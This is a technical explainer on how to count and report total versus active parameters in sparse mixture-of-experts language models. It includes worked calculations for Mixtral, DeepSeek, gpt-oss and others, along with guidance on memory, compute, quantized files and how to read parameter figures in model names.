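# Total and active parameters: reporting the size of sparse AI models, estimating their compute and applying legal thresholds

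## What total and active parameters measure

Total parameters and active parameters are two measures of the size of a large language model. The total count covers every learned number the model stores, while the active count covers only those used to process one small piece of text. The two are equal in older designs, but they differ in most of today's large models with published designs, sometimes by a factor of more than thirty. Using one count where the other belongs gives wrong estimates of memory, running cost or training compute, and some laws now impose duties based on training compute.

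### Parameters, tokens and layers

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers until the network predicts text well, and afterwards they stay fixed. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or piece of a word. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

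Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately, multiplying its list of numbers by large matrices that hold most of the layer's parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the usual sizes as about 4D² parameters for attention and 12D² for the feed-forward block, where D is the length of each token's list. If D is 1,000, attention has about 4 million parameters and the feed-forward block about 12 million. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so it would use all 16 million in this layer.

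### Experts and the router

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer keeps the attention part but replaces the single feed-forward block with several, called experts. A small extra matrix, the router, computes a score for every expert from the token's list of numbers. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with eight experts in every layer, of which the router selects two. The selection is made separately for each token at each layer, so neighbouring tokens can use different experts.

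The experts in a sparse model mostly don't specialize in subjects such as chemistry or French, despite their name. Jiang and colleagues found that their router picked experts in nearly the same proportions for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts. The patterns they did find looked more like syntax. For example, the router kept sending the indentation in computer code to the same experts. So even if users never ask about some subjects, an operator can't leave out any experts, because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

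### A toy layer with eight experts

Suppose the layer above, with D = 1,000, has eight experts of 12 million parameters each, and its router chooses two of them for each token. The router adds 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 parameters, few enough to ignore.

- Total parameters: 4 million + 8 × 12 million = 100 million
- Active parameters: 4 million + 2 × 12 million = 28 million
- Sparsity factor (total divided by active): 100 / 28 ≈ 3.6

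The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the general form of this sum. If the shared parts have S parameters and each expert has P, the total is S + 8P and the active count is S + 2P. The ratio of total to active parameters is 3.6 rather than 8 / 2 = 4 because attention runs for every token and is included in both counts. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) instead defines sparsity as the ratio of total to active experts, which is 4 for the toy layer. A common mistake is to multiply the whole dense layer by eight, which gives 128 million parameters because it counts attention eight times.

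If the toy model had 64 experts instead of eight and still used two per token, its total would rise to 772 million parameters while its active count stayed at 28 million. The total would then be nearly 28 times the active count. This design is appealing because adding experts increases the parameters stored but hardly changes the arithmetic per token. Some models also have a shared expert, which runs for every token regardless of which others the router selects. Adding one to the original eight would bring the total to 112 million and the active count to 40 million, lowering the ratio of total to active parameters from about 3.6 to 2.8.

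The sparse toy layer uses 28 million parameters per token. It therefore does less arithmetic than a dense layer of 100 million parameters, but more than the original dense layer, which uses 16 million.

### Total parameters set the storage

Every expert must be stored, whether or not the current token uses it. The space a model needs is its total parameter count times the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the toy layer takes 200 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes two terabytes at 16 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits, so converting a parameter count to gigabytes requires knowing the precision. Precision can also vary within a model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes models that use 4 bits per parameter for the experts the router chooses among.

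Working memory complicates the sum. While a model handles a conversation, it keeps intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache, and parameter counts are a poor guide to the cache's size. *How To Scale Your Model* gives an example in which a single conversation of about 8,000 tokens needs 8 gigabytes, or about a megabyte per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later DeepSeek model, gives 890 bytes per token for the main part of its cache. The difference, more than a thousandfold, comes from the design of the attention part and the precision of the cache.

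Parameters that can be stored outside the chips' fast memory also complicate the total. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables, which the system can fetch from the host computer's ordinary memory as needed. Its total is 552 billion without the tables or 748 billion with them. Estimates of storage should include the tables, even though they need not take up space on the chips.

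### Active parameters set the arithmetic

When a model runs, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. The toy layer therefore uses about 56 million FLOP per token, compared with 200 million if all eight experts ran. Training takes about three times as many FLOP per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. The usual estimate of training compute is therefore 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

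The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which uses no parameters and grows with the length of the text. By the textbook's calculation, this work equals all the rest in a typical dense model once the text reaches about 8D tokens, or some 64,000 tokens when D is 8,000. For the toy layer, the same algebra gives 14,000 tokens. This work is negligible for short texts, but for very long ones it can affect the total more than the number of active parameters does. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more active parameters than its predecessor V3.2, but with a million tokens of context it needs only 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2, because DeepSeek redesigned the attention mechanism, which makes these comparisons.

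Some models have more than one active count. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating output, because most prompt tokens skip the upper half of the network. An active count for such a model needs to specify which phase it covers.

### Why a busy service reads nearly all the experts

Active parameters alone don't determine a model's speed or price, because arithmetic is only one of the things that take time. The chip also has to fetch parameters from memory, which is slow. In a blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the chip designer Reiner Pope said that most current chips could do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one parameter.

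A model generates one token at a time. With a single user, the chip would fetch a parameter, use it once and wait for the next. Providers therefore batch many users' requests, so that each fetched parameter is used for many tokens. Pope estimates that the cost per token can be a thousand times higher without batching.

In a sparse model, though, different users' tokens go to different experts. Suppose the router in the toy layer spreads tokens evenly. Any one token skips a given expert with probability 3/4, so a batch of B tokens, one from each user, all skip it with probability (3/4)^B. The expected number of experts that the chip must read is

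8 × [1 − (3/4)^B]

which comes to 2 for one user, 3.5 for two, 5.5 for four and 7.2 for eight. With eight users, then, the chip already reads about 90 of the layer's 100 million parameters at each step, although each token still uses only 28 million.

In models with more experts, the share of experts in use grows more slowly with batch size. For DeepSeek-R1, which picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues (2026), in *XShare*, calculate that a batch of 8 uses about 57 experts and a batch of 32 about 163, close to what they observed. Routers pick some experts more often than others, which slows the growth further. Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026), in *SlimWise*, measured a Qwen model that also picks 8 of 256. With a batch of 64, each step read about 75% of the expert parameters, where the formula predicts 87%. With their largest batch, it read nearly all of them. *FluxMoE*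 (2026) reports measurements at a batch size of 256, where GLM-4.5 used nearly 100% of its experts and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B used over 70%.

In a busy service, fetching time grows with the total count and arithmetic time grows with the active count. The slower of the two determines the overall speed. If we ignore the KV cache, the two times are equal when the batch reaches about 300 times the sparsity factor, or roughly 1,070 users for the toy layer. This batch size depends heavily on how the sparsity factor is defined. In his worked example, Pope took the factor for DeepSeek-V3 to be 8, from 32 active experts out of 256, which gives a batch of 2,400. His rounded parameter counts for the model, 700 billion total and 37 billion active, give a factor of 19 and a batch of about 5,700.

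Reading a prompt is different, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once and use each fetched parameter for many of them. Park and colleagues tested this by removing experts from the Qwen model while keeping the number chosen per token at eight, so the total parameter count fell but the active count stayed the same. The model read prompts at almost the same speed as before and wrote up to about 50% faster.

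Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that a sparse model costs less to run than a dense model with the same total parameter count, but more than a dense model with the same active count. The cost also depends on traffic between chips and the number of layers, especially when the provider wants fast output, and a parameter count shows neither.

### What the counts say about ability

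The evidence suggests that the number of facts a sparse model can store depends more on its total parameters than on its active parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that, across 41 open sparse models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual recall and active parameters for 41%. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) discusses an earlier controlled experiment on a model with 32 experts that used 8.8% of its parameters per token. A dense model with the same total had only 1.3 times the sparse model's capacity to store facts. If capacity were proportional to active parameters, the dense model would have had about eleven times as much.

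Reasoning depends more on the amount of computation per token. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of sparse models on fixed compute budgets. Scores on memory tests improved with more total parameters. Among models that predicted text equally well, those with more active compute reasoned better, and reasoning also depended on the amount of training text per parameter. DeepSeek saw a similar pattern in its own models. The smaller V4-Flash (284 billion total parameters, 13 billion active) trails V4-Pro (1.6 trillion total, 49 billion active) on knowledge but comes close on reasoning when allowed to write out more intermediate steps.

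Liew and colleagues found that total parameters alone explained 93% of the differences in their models' general skill at predicting text, while active parameters alone explained 64%. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters and were all trained on the same amount of text, so this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger with different training data.

Data and training methods can matter more than either parameter count. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash matches that of V4-Pro on world knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the total parameters, and partly credits better training data. The one-third figure is a little generous because it leaves out 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which are meant to hold memorised material. Including them raises the share to 47%. That is still less than half the parameters for about the same level of knowledge,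 so total size is a fair guide to knowledge only among models of similar age and training.

The table below matches common questions to the figure that answers them, with the toy layer as the example.

| Question | Figure to use | Toy layer | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it fit in memory? | Total parameters × bytes per parameter | 200 MB at 16 bits | KV cache for each conversation; parameters kept off the chips |
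| What did training cost, in compute? | 6 × active parameters × training tokens | 168 million FLOP per training token | Long texts; the price in money also depends on the chips and how well the run used them |
| What does a query cost to read? | 2 × active parameters × prompt tokens | 56 million FLOP per token | Prompt length; a separate active count for reading, in some models |
| What does the answer cost to write? | Both counts, plus the batch size | 28 million parameters read per step for one user, about 90 million for eight | KV cache, traffic between chips, number of layers |
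| How much can it know? | Total parameters, as a rough guide | 100 million | Quality and amount of training data |
| How well does it reason? | Neither; use test results | None | Active compute, training data, length of the written-out reasoning |

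## Counting a sparse model's parameters from its published configuration

Developers who release a model's parameters usually also publish a configuration file, a short list of the model's dimensions. Multiplying those dimensions gives the parameter counts, so anyone can recompute a published size with a calculator. Two careful people may still get different answers, because developers follow different rules about which parameters to count.

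### The procedure

1. Read off the width (the length of each token's list of numbers), the number of layers, the attention heads, the size and number of experts, the number chosen per token and the size of the vocabulary.
2. Count the parameters in one layer's attention part, one expert and one router.
3. Multiply each by the number of layers that contain it, then add the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back.
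4. Sum once with all the experts, for the total, and once with only the chosen ones, for the active count.

Mixtral 8x7B, the eight-expert model from the French developer Mistral AI, is simple enough to work by hand. LlamaFinetuneBase's *Mixtral-v0.1-8x7B / config.json*, a copy of its configuration on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, has these entries:

| Entry | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
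| hidden_size | Width | 4,096 |
| num_hidden_layers | Layers | 32 |
| num_attention_heads | Query heads | 32 |
| num_key_value_heads | Key-value heads | 8 |
| intermediate_size | Expert width | 14,336 |
| num_local_experts | Experts per layer | 8 |
| num_experts_per_tok | Experts chosen per token | 2 |
| vocab_size | Tokens in the vocabulary | 32,000 |
| tie_word_embeddings | Whether input and output share a table | false |

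### Mixtral 8x7B in full

The attention part of each layer has four matrices: query, key, value and output. The query and output matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million parameters each. The key and value matrices are a quarter of that size, because Mixtral has only 8 key-value heads for its 32 query heads. Jiang and colleagues report a head dimension of 128, so each of these two matrices has 4,096 × 8 × 128 = 4.2 million parameters. The four matrices total 41.9 million parameters per layer.

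Each expert has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336, or 176.2 million parameters. Older feed-forward blocks had two matrices, and assuming two here would lower the model's calculated total to 31.7 billion.

| Part | Calculation | Total | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 32 layers × 41.9 million | 1.342 billion | 1.342 billion |
| Experts | 32 layers × 8 or 2 experts × 176.2 million | 45.097 billion | 11.274 billion |
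| Routers | 32 layers × 4,096 × 8 | 0.001 billion | 0.001 billion |
| Input table and output head | 2 × 32,000 × 4,096 | 0.262 billion | 0.262 billion |
| Normalisation (small rescaling steps) | 65 × 4,096 | under 0.001 billion | under 0.001 billion |
| Sum | | 46.70 billion | 12.88 billion |

These sums match the 46.7 billion total and 12.9 billion active that Jiang and colleagues announced. The sparsity factor is 3.6.

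Mixtral's total is less than 8 × 7 = 56 billion because the experts share everything else in the model, as in the toy layer. With a single expert per layer, Mixtral would have about 7.2 billion parameters, of which 1.6 billion are in attention and the two tables.

Liew and colleagues quickly estimate the parameter count as layers × width² × (4 + 3 × experts × expert width / width). For Mixtral, this gives 47.2 billion total parameters and, with 2 experts in place of 8, 13.4 billion active parameters. The active figure is 4% too high. The 4 in the formula assumes full-size key and value matrices, but Mixtral's are smaller, so the correct value is 2.5. The formula also leaves out the two embedding tables.

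Head size also needs to be looked up. In Mixtral it equals the width divided by the number of query heads, but that isn't true of every model. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has a width of 2,880 and 64 query heads of 64 numbers each. Dividing 2,880 by 64 gives 45, and a count based on 45 would put attention at 0.67 billion parameters instead of the 0.96 billion in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

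### Whether embeddings count as active

The input table, or embedding, has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the current token's row, which takes no multiplication. To score every possible next token, the model multiplies its final list of numbers by the whole output head (also called the unembedding), which takes much more arithmetic. It therefore makes sense to count the output head as active and leave out the input table when estimating arithmetic. OpenAI states this rule for the gpt-oss models.

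Other developers count differently. Mistral's 12.9 billion must include both tables, since the output head alone would give 12.7 billion. Liew and colleagues exclude both, from the total as well. Here are the active counts of four models under each rule, in billions:

| Model | Neither table | Output head only | Both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.03 | 3.61 | 4.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.55 | 5.13 | 5.71 |
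| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.62 | 12.75 | 12.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 37.5 |

The choice hardly affects Mixtral, which has a small vocabulary, but it can raise or lower the active count of gpt-oss-20b by 16%. The two gpt-oss models share a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and the same width, so their tables are the same size and make up a larger share of the smaller model.

DeepSeek's notes on V3's active parameters are inconsistent. One version of *README WEIGHTS* gives 36.7 billion, including 0.9 billion each for the input table and the output head. Another version gives 36.6 billion, including only the output head. Leaving out the input table should lower the total by 0.9 billion, not 0.1 billion. The count in the next part supports 36.6 billion with only the output head included.

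### Shared experts and initial dense layers

Unlike Mixtral, whose layers are uniform, DeepSeek-V3 has three dense layers at the start, and each of its other 58 layers has a shared expert in addition to the 256 that the router chooses among. The specification site ApX lists a width of 7,168 and an expert width of 2,048, so one expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44.0 million parameters.

- All routed experts: 58 × 256 × 44.0 million = 653.9 billion
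- Everything else: 671 − 653.9 = 17.1 billion
- The eight chosen experts: 58 × 8 × 44.0 million = 20.4 billion
- Active, with both tables: 17.1 + 20.4 = 37.5 billion
- Active, with the output head only: 36.6 billion

Taking the remainder from the published total avoids the need to work through DeepSeek's unusual attention matrices, but it is less precise. The total of 671 billion is rounded, so the active count could be off by up to half a billion in either direction. Even with that error, the count including both tables cannot be 36.7 billion.

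A common mistake is to multiply the experts by all 61 layers, which gives 688 billion parameters for the routed experts alone, more than the whole model has. Leaving out the shared expert is harder to notice because it removes only 2.6 billion parameters, which is 0.4% of the total but 7% of the active count. ApX's figures of 257 experts with 9 active already include the shared expert, so adding it again would count it twice.

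### Extra prediction modules

Some models come with an additional module that predicts tokens further ahead, which can speed up text generation. The main model works without it. DeepSeek-V3 has one such module, so its size appears as both 671 and 685 billion parameters. DeepSeek explains that the download contains 671 billion parameters for the main model and 14 billion for the module. It counts 11.5 billion of those 14 billion as unique to the module, and second copies of the input table and output head would account for most of the rest.

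The better figure for comparing models is 671 billion, because many models have no such module. Disk space depends on all 685 billion parameters.

The gap can be larger in newer models. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has a headline size of 284 billion parameters, but FriendliAI (2026) lists a July release at 304 billion, with 43 ordinary layers and three prediction layers. An average ordinary layer has 284 / 43 = 6.6 billion parameters, so three more of that size would add about 20 billion, which matches the difference. For V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis found 1.6 trillion on the preview's model card and 1.7 trillion on the card for the August release, so anyone giving a figure for these models should name the release.

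### N-gram embedding tables

A few recent models have very large tables of information about n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. For each token, the model computes a row number from that token and the few before it, fetches that row and adds it to the token's list of numbers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, point out that the amount of computation depends on the number of tokens the model reads, not the size of the table. The tables therefore add billions of parameters to the total and almost nothing to the active count.

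Developers disagree about whether to include n-gram tables in the total. The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives 1.6 trillion total parameters, including 135 billion in n-gram tables. The Hugging Face user kernelpool breaks the total down in *LongCat-2.0-3bit-UVMAX*: 1.47 trillion in experts, 135 billion in n-gram tables, 31.4 billion in attention and dense blocks, 2.8 billion in the ordinary input table and output head, and 0.6 billion in routers and a component that selects which earlier tokens to attend to. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, instead gives Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 125 billion parameters and lists another 51 billion in n-gram tables separately.

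| Model | N-gram tables | Total without them | Total with them | Developer's headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 135 billion | 1.50 trillion | 1.64 trillion | With |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31.4 billion | 37.1 billion | 68.5 billion | With |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 125 billion | 176 billion | Without |

By the headlines, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is 1.8 times as large as LongCat-Flash-Lite. Without the tables it's 3.4 times as large.

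There is some evidence that these table parameters improve performance. Liu and colleagues trained a second version of LongCat-Flash-Lite with the same total parameters but with extra experts in place of the tables. After training on 1.3 trillion tokens, the version with tables scored higher on 9 of 11 benchmarks. But they also found that tables lose their advantage once they exceed about half of the total, and the Qwen Team saw benchmark scores level off as it enlarged its tables. Table and expert parameters aren't interchangeable, so it's best to report table parameters separately.

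### Active counts that vary by token

Meituan's earlier model LongCat-Flash has 560 billion total parameters, and its active count varies by token. Each layer has 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged. The router picks 12 experts from the combined pool for each token, so an easy token can use fewer ordinary experts than a hard one. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the active count ranges from 18.6 to 31.3 billion and averages about 27 billion.

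These figures are consistent. Going from no ordinary experts to 12 per layer adds 12.7 billion active parameters, or 1.06 billion across all layers for each additional expert per layer. The average token uses about 8 ordinary experts per layer, which gives 18.6 + 8 × 1.06 = 27.1 billion active parameters.

The average is the right figure for training compute, and using the maximum would overstate compute by 16%. The average is also stable, since Meituan adjusted the router during training to keep the average number of ordinary experts within 1% of its target. The standard deviation was still about 3 experts, so the average may well differ for text unlike the training data.

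A model's published active parameter count isn't always its average. Liu and colleagues describe LongCat-Flash-Lite as having about 3 billion active parameters, with a range of 2.9 to 4.5 billion. It also picks 12 experts from a pool in which two-thirds of the experts are ordinary. If it averages 8 ordinary experts as well, its average active count is about 4.0 billion, a third more than the published 3 billion.

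### How compressed files mislead

Dividing a file's size by two bytes per parameter no longer gives a fair parameter count for many large models, because developers compress the parameters to 8 or 4 bits. The files for gpt-oss-120b take up 60.8 GiB, or 65.3 billion bytes, which would suggest 33 billion parameters at 16 bits each or 65 billion at 8 bits. The model has 116.8 billion. OpenAI stores the experts at 4.25 bits per parameter, including a quarter of a bit for scaling factors that small groups of parameters share. The experts therefore take up 60.9 billion bytes, and the remaining 2.1 billion parameters take up 4.2 billion bytes at 16 bits each, for a total of 65.1 billion.

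The same reasoning works for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its files take 865 gigabytes, according to 4o4 AI's *DeepSeek V4 almost on the frontier a fraction of the price*, so someone who assumed 8 bits per parameter would report 865 billion parameters, about half the true 1.6 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 384 experts of width 3,072. If every layer has 384 experts, the experts hold 1.55 trillion parameters in total and take about 822 gigabytes at 4.25 bits per parameter. That leaves 43 gigabytes for everything else, most of which DeepSeek stores at 8 bits.

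The automatic parameter counts on Hugging Face's pages can also be wrong. Software often packs two 4-bit parameters into one 8-bit number, so a count of stored numbers is too low. The forum thread *Less Trainable Parameters after quantization* gives an example in which 16 parameters become 8 stored numbers. The page for NVIDIA's 4-bit copy of DeepSeek-R1, which has the same dimensions as V3, shows 397 billion parameters. Packing halves the 654 billion expert parameters to 327 billion, and one scaling factor for every 16 parameters adds 41 billion. The other 17 billion parameters bring the sum to 385 billion. If the copy also keeps the 14-billion-parameter prediction module uncompressed, the sum is 399 billion, within 1% of the number on the page.

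With 32-bit numbers the error can be worse, because each one has room for eight 4-bit parameters. The page for Red Hat AI's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-INT4* shows 8 billion parameters for a 30-billion-parameter model. But kernelpool's compressed copy of LongCat-2.0 also uses 32-bit numbers, and its page correctly shows 1.6 trillion. Integer formats such as U8 or I32 in a page's list of number types are a reason to check the count.

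### Checks that catch a wrong count

- Work backwards from the two published figures. Total minus active equals the parameters in the experts that a token skips. For Mixtral, (46.7 − 12.9) / 6 gives 5.6 billion per expert and leaves 1.6 billion for the shared parts. Maginative's *Mistral Unveils Mixtral 8x7B* gives 56 billion total and 12 billion active. That implies 7.3 billion per expert, and two such experts already exceed 12 billion. For models such as gpt-oss, which leave the input table out of the active count, subtract it from the total first.
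- Add up any breakdown for both counts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides Mixtral into about 5 billion shared parameters and eight experts of 5.25 billion. The total comes out right at 47 billion, but the active count would be 5 + 2 × 5.25 = 15.5 billion, not the 13 billion it gives.
- Recompute the total from the configuration even when the published pair looks plausible. In its documentation, Mistral AI's *Mixtral 8x7B* page gives the total as 45 billion in the text and 47 billion in a table. Working backwards from 45 billion and 12.9 billion gives a believable 2.2 billion of shared parameters, so only the full count shows that 45 is wrong.
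- Divide the file size in bits by the total. The result should be slightly above the stated precision: gpt-oss-120b comes to 4.5 bits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 4.3. The experts in kernelpool's "3-bit" file take 3.5 bits each, once the scaling factors are included. A result below the stated precision means that the total is too high or some files are missing.
- Try to match any leftover difference to a known part, such as one vocabulary table, the shared experts, a prediction layer or the n-gram tables.
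- If the difference remains, read the headers of the parameter files, which list the name, shape and number format of every matrix. *How much of this pack is actually 4-bit?* is a browser tool that does this without downloading the model. For packed matrices, multiply the stored shape by the number of parameters in each stored number, and leave out the scaling factors.

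## Reading the parameter figures in model names

The names of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often include a size such as 120b or 17B, where B stands for billion. Different developers use this number for the total parameter count, the active count, the rough size of the model with a single expert, or a count that leaves out lookup tables. The table shows how to read the main forms and the mistake each is likely to cause.

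| Form | Example | Correct reading | Likely mistake | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rounded total | gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion total | All 120 billion work on every token | Active count 23 times too high |
| Experts × size | Mixtral 8x7B | 8 experts per layer; about 7 billion parameters if there were only one | 7 billion active | Active count 1.8 times too low |
| Total, then active | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion total, 22 billion active | It fits where a 22-billion model fits | Memory 11 times too low |
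| Active only | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 2.7 billion active | 2.7 billion total | Total 5.3 times too low |
| Active, then total | OLMoE-1B-7B | 1 billion active, 7 billion total | 1 billion total | Total 7 times too low |
| Active, then experts | Llama 4 Maverick 17B-128E | 17 billion active, 128 experts | 17 × 128 = 2.2 trillion total | Total 5.4 times too high |
| "Effective" size | Gemma 4 E2B | About 2 billion without certain lookup tables | 2 billion to store | Total 2.6 times too low |
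| No size | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Look it up | "Flash" means small | Varies |

### Names with a total, an active count or both

OpenAI calls its models 120b and 20b "for simplicity". The true totals are 116.8 and 20.9 billion parameters, so the rounding hardly matters. The names also leave out the active counts, which matters more. The smaller model uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and the larger uses 5.1 billion, so the smaller does about 70% as much arithmetic per token, even though the totals in the names differ by a factor of six and OpenAI itself describes the smaller model as six times smaller.

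Model names with an A are clearer when they give both total and active parameter counts. Google DeepMind explains that the A in Gemma 4 26B A4B stands for active parameters. A buyer who plans for the smaller number will still underestimate the memory the model needs. Google estimates that 26B A4B needs 57.7 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, including 20% for overhead. A dense model with 4 billion parameters would need about 10 gigabytes on the same basis.

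Rounding can distort small active counts. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists LFM2.5 8B-A1B with 1.5 billion active parameters, 50% more than the 1 billion in its name.

Some names give only the active count. In 2024 Qwen released Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has 14.3 billion total parameters, and compared it with DeepSeekMoE 16B, which has 16.4 billion in total and 2.8 billion active. The two models are close in size on both measures, but the numbers in their names differ by a factor of about six because the first is an active count and the second is a total.

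The name OLMoE-1B-7B gives the active count first. When a name has two sizes, the smaller one must be the active count, because a model can't use more parameters than it stores. The same check reveals swapped entries in databases. For example, ApX's *GPT-OSS 120B* lists 117 billion active parameters and 5.1 billion total expert parameters. Using that active count in the formula for training compute would give a result 23 times too high.

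### Names with a number of experts

A 2025 Red Hat guide to model names puts Mixtral 8x7B's active parameters at 7 billion. The model uses two experts per token and actually has 12.9 billion active parameters. But the guide avoids calculating the total as 8 times 7 billion, which would be 20% too high.

Meta's Llama 4 models, from April 2025, combine the active count with the number of experts. Llama 4 Scout 17B-16E has a total of 109 billion parameters, as Red Hat notes, not 16 × 17 = 272 billion. The multiplication fails because most of the 17 billion active parameters are shared. Llama 4's router chooses one expert per token, so each token skips 15 of Scout's 16:

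- Each expert, summed over all layers: (109 − 17) / 15 = 6.1 billion
- Shared parts: 17 − 6.1 = 10.9 billion

For Maverick, with 128 experts and about 400 billion total parameters, the same calculation gives 3.0 billion per expert. Maverick has eight times as many experts as Scout but less than four times as many total parameters. Readers can't work out the total from names like these because the names don't include the size of an expert.

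### "Effective" sizes

Google used the names E2B and E4B in 2025 for Gemma 3n, a family of models for phones and laptops. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* gives their raw parameter counts as 5 and 8 billion. According to the *Gemma 3n model overview*, E2B normally loads over 5 billion parameters but can run with 1.91 billion in working memory. To do this, the device keeps some tables in ordinary storage and doesn't load the parts that handle images and sound. Google's *Gemma 3n E2B* page gives that model's raw count as 6 billion rather than 5 billion.

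The tables hold per-layer embeddings, which are small extra lists of numbers that these models look up for each token at every layer, in addition to the usual input table. Like n-gram tables, they need almost no arithmetic. Gemma 4 kept the E names. Google DeepMind lists E2B at 2.3 billion effective parameters, or 5.1 billion with embeddings, and E4B at 4.5 billion, or 8 billion with embeddings. Both models are dense, so "effective" here refers neither to experts nor to ability.

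An effective parameter count is reasonable for estimating arithmetic but not storage. Google estimates that Gemma 4 E2B needs 11.4 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, while a model with 2 billion parameters would need 4.8. Yet Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, says that the "effective 2 billion and 4 billion parameter footprint" saves memory and battery life.

The label has confused experienced readers. The software developer Simon Willison quoted Google's explanation and added, "I don't entirely understand that". The investor Tomasz Tunguz took E4B to have 4 billion parameters and compared it with an unconfirmed 1.8 trillion for GPT-4o. He calculated that the model size needed for the same ability had shrunk 450-fold in 23 months. Using E4B's full 8 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 225-fold.

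### Names without a size

DeepSeek's and Kimi's main models have no size in their names, and words such as Flash or Small are a poor guide to size. In Raschka's table, models with Flash in their names range from 30 billion total parameters (Qwen3 Coder Flash) to 552 billion (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion, slightly more than gpt-oss-120b.

Version numbers are a poor guide to model size. Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code all have about 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, but K3 has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active. Headlines may give only the total, as *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* does (Stanciuc, 2026).

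### Stated counts of the main models

The table uses the developers' own figures for Mixtral, Qwen1.5-MoE, gpt-oss and Gemma 4. The figures for Muse Spark Open come from Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and those for Llama 4 Scout come from Red Hat. Kimi K2's total of 1.04 trillion comes from leerob's *Mixture of Experts*, because Raschka gives a less exact 1 trillion. The remaining figures are from Raschka.

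| Model | Release | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Sparsity factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Dec 2023 | 46.7 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Early 2024 | 14.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 | 37 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B-16E | Apr 2025 | 109 | 17 | 6.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B-128E | Apr 2025 | 400 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 235 | 22 | 11 |
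| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1,040 | 32 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 116.8 | 5.1 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 20.9 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Feb 2026 | 397 | 17 | 23 |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744 | 40 | 19 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mar 2026 | 119 | 6.6 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Apr 2026 | 5.1 | 2.3 "effective" | Dense |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apr 2026 | 8 | 4.5 "effective" | Dense |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Apr 2026 | 25.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
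| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 284 | 13 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B-A55B | Jun 2026 | 550 | 55 | 10 |
| MiniMax M3 | Jun 2026 | 428 | 23 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 27 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Aug 2026 | 125, plus 51 in n-gram tables | 6 | 21 |
| Hy4-preview | Aug 2026 | 770, plus 10 in a prediction module | 49 | 16 |
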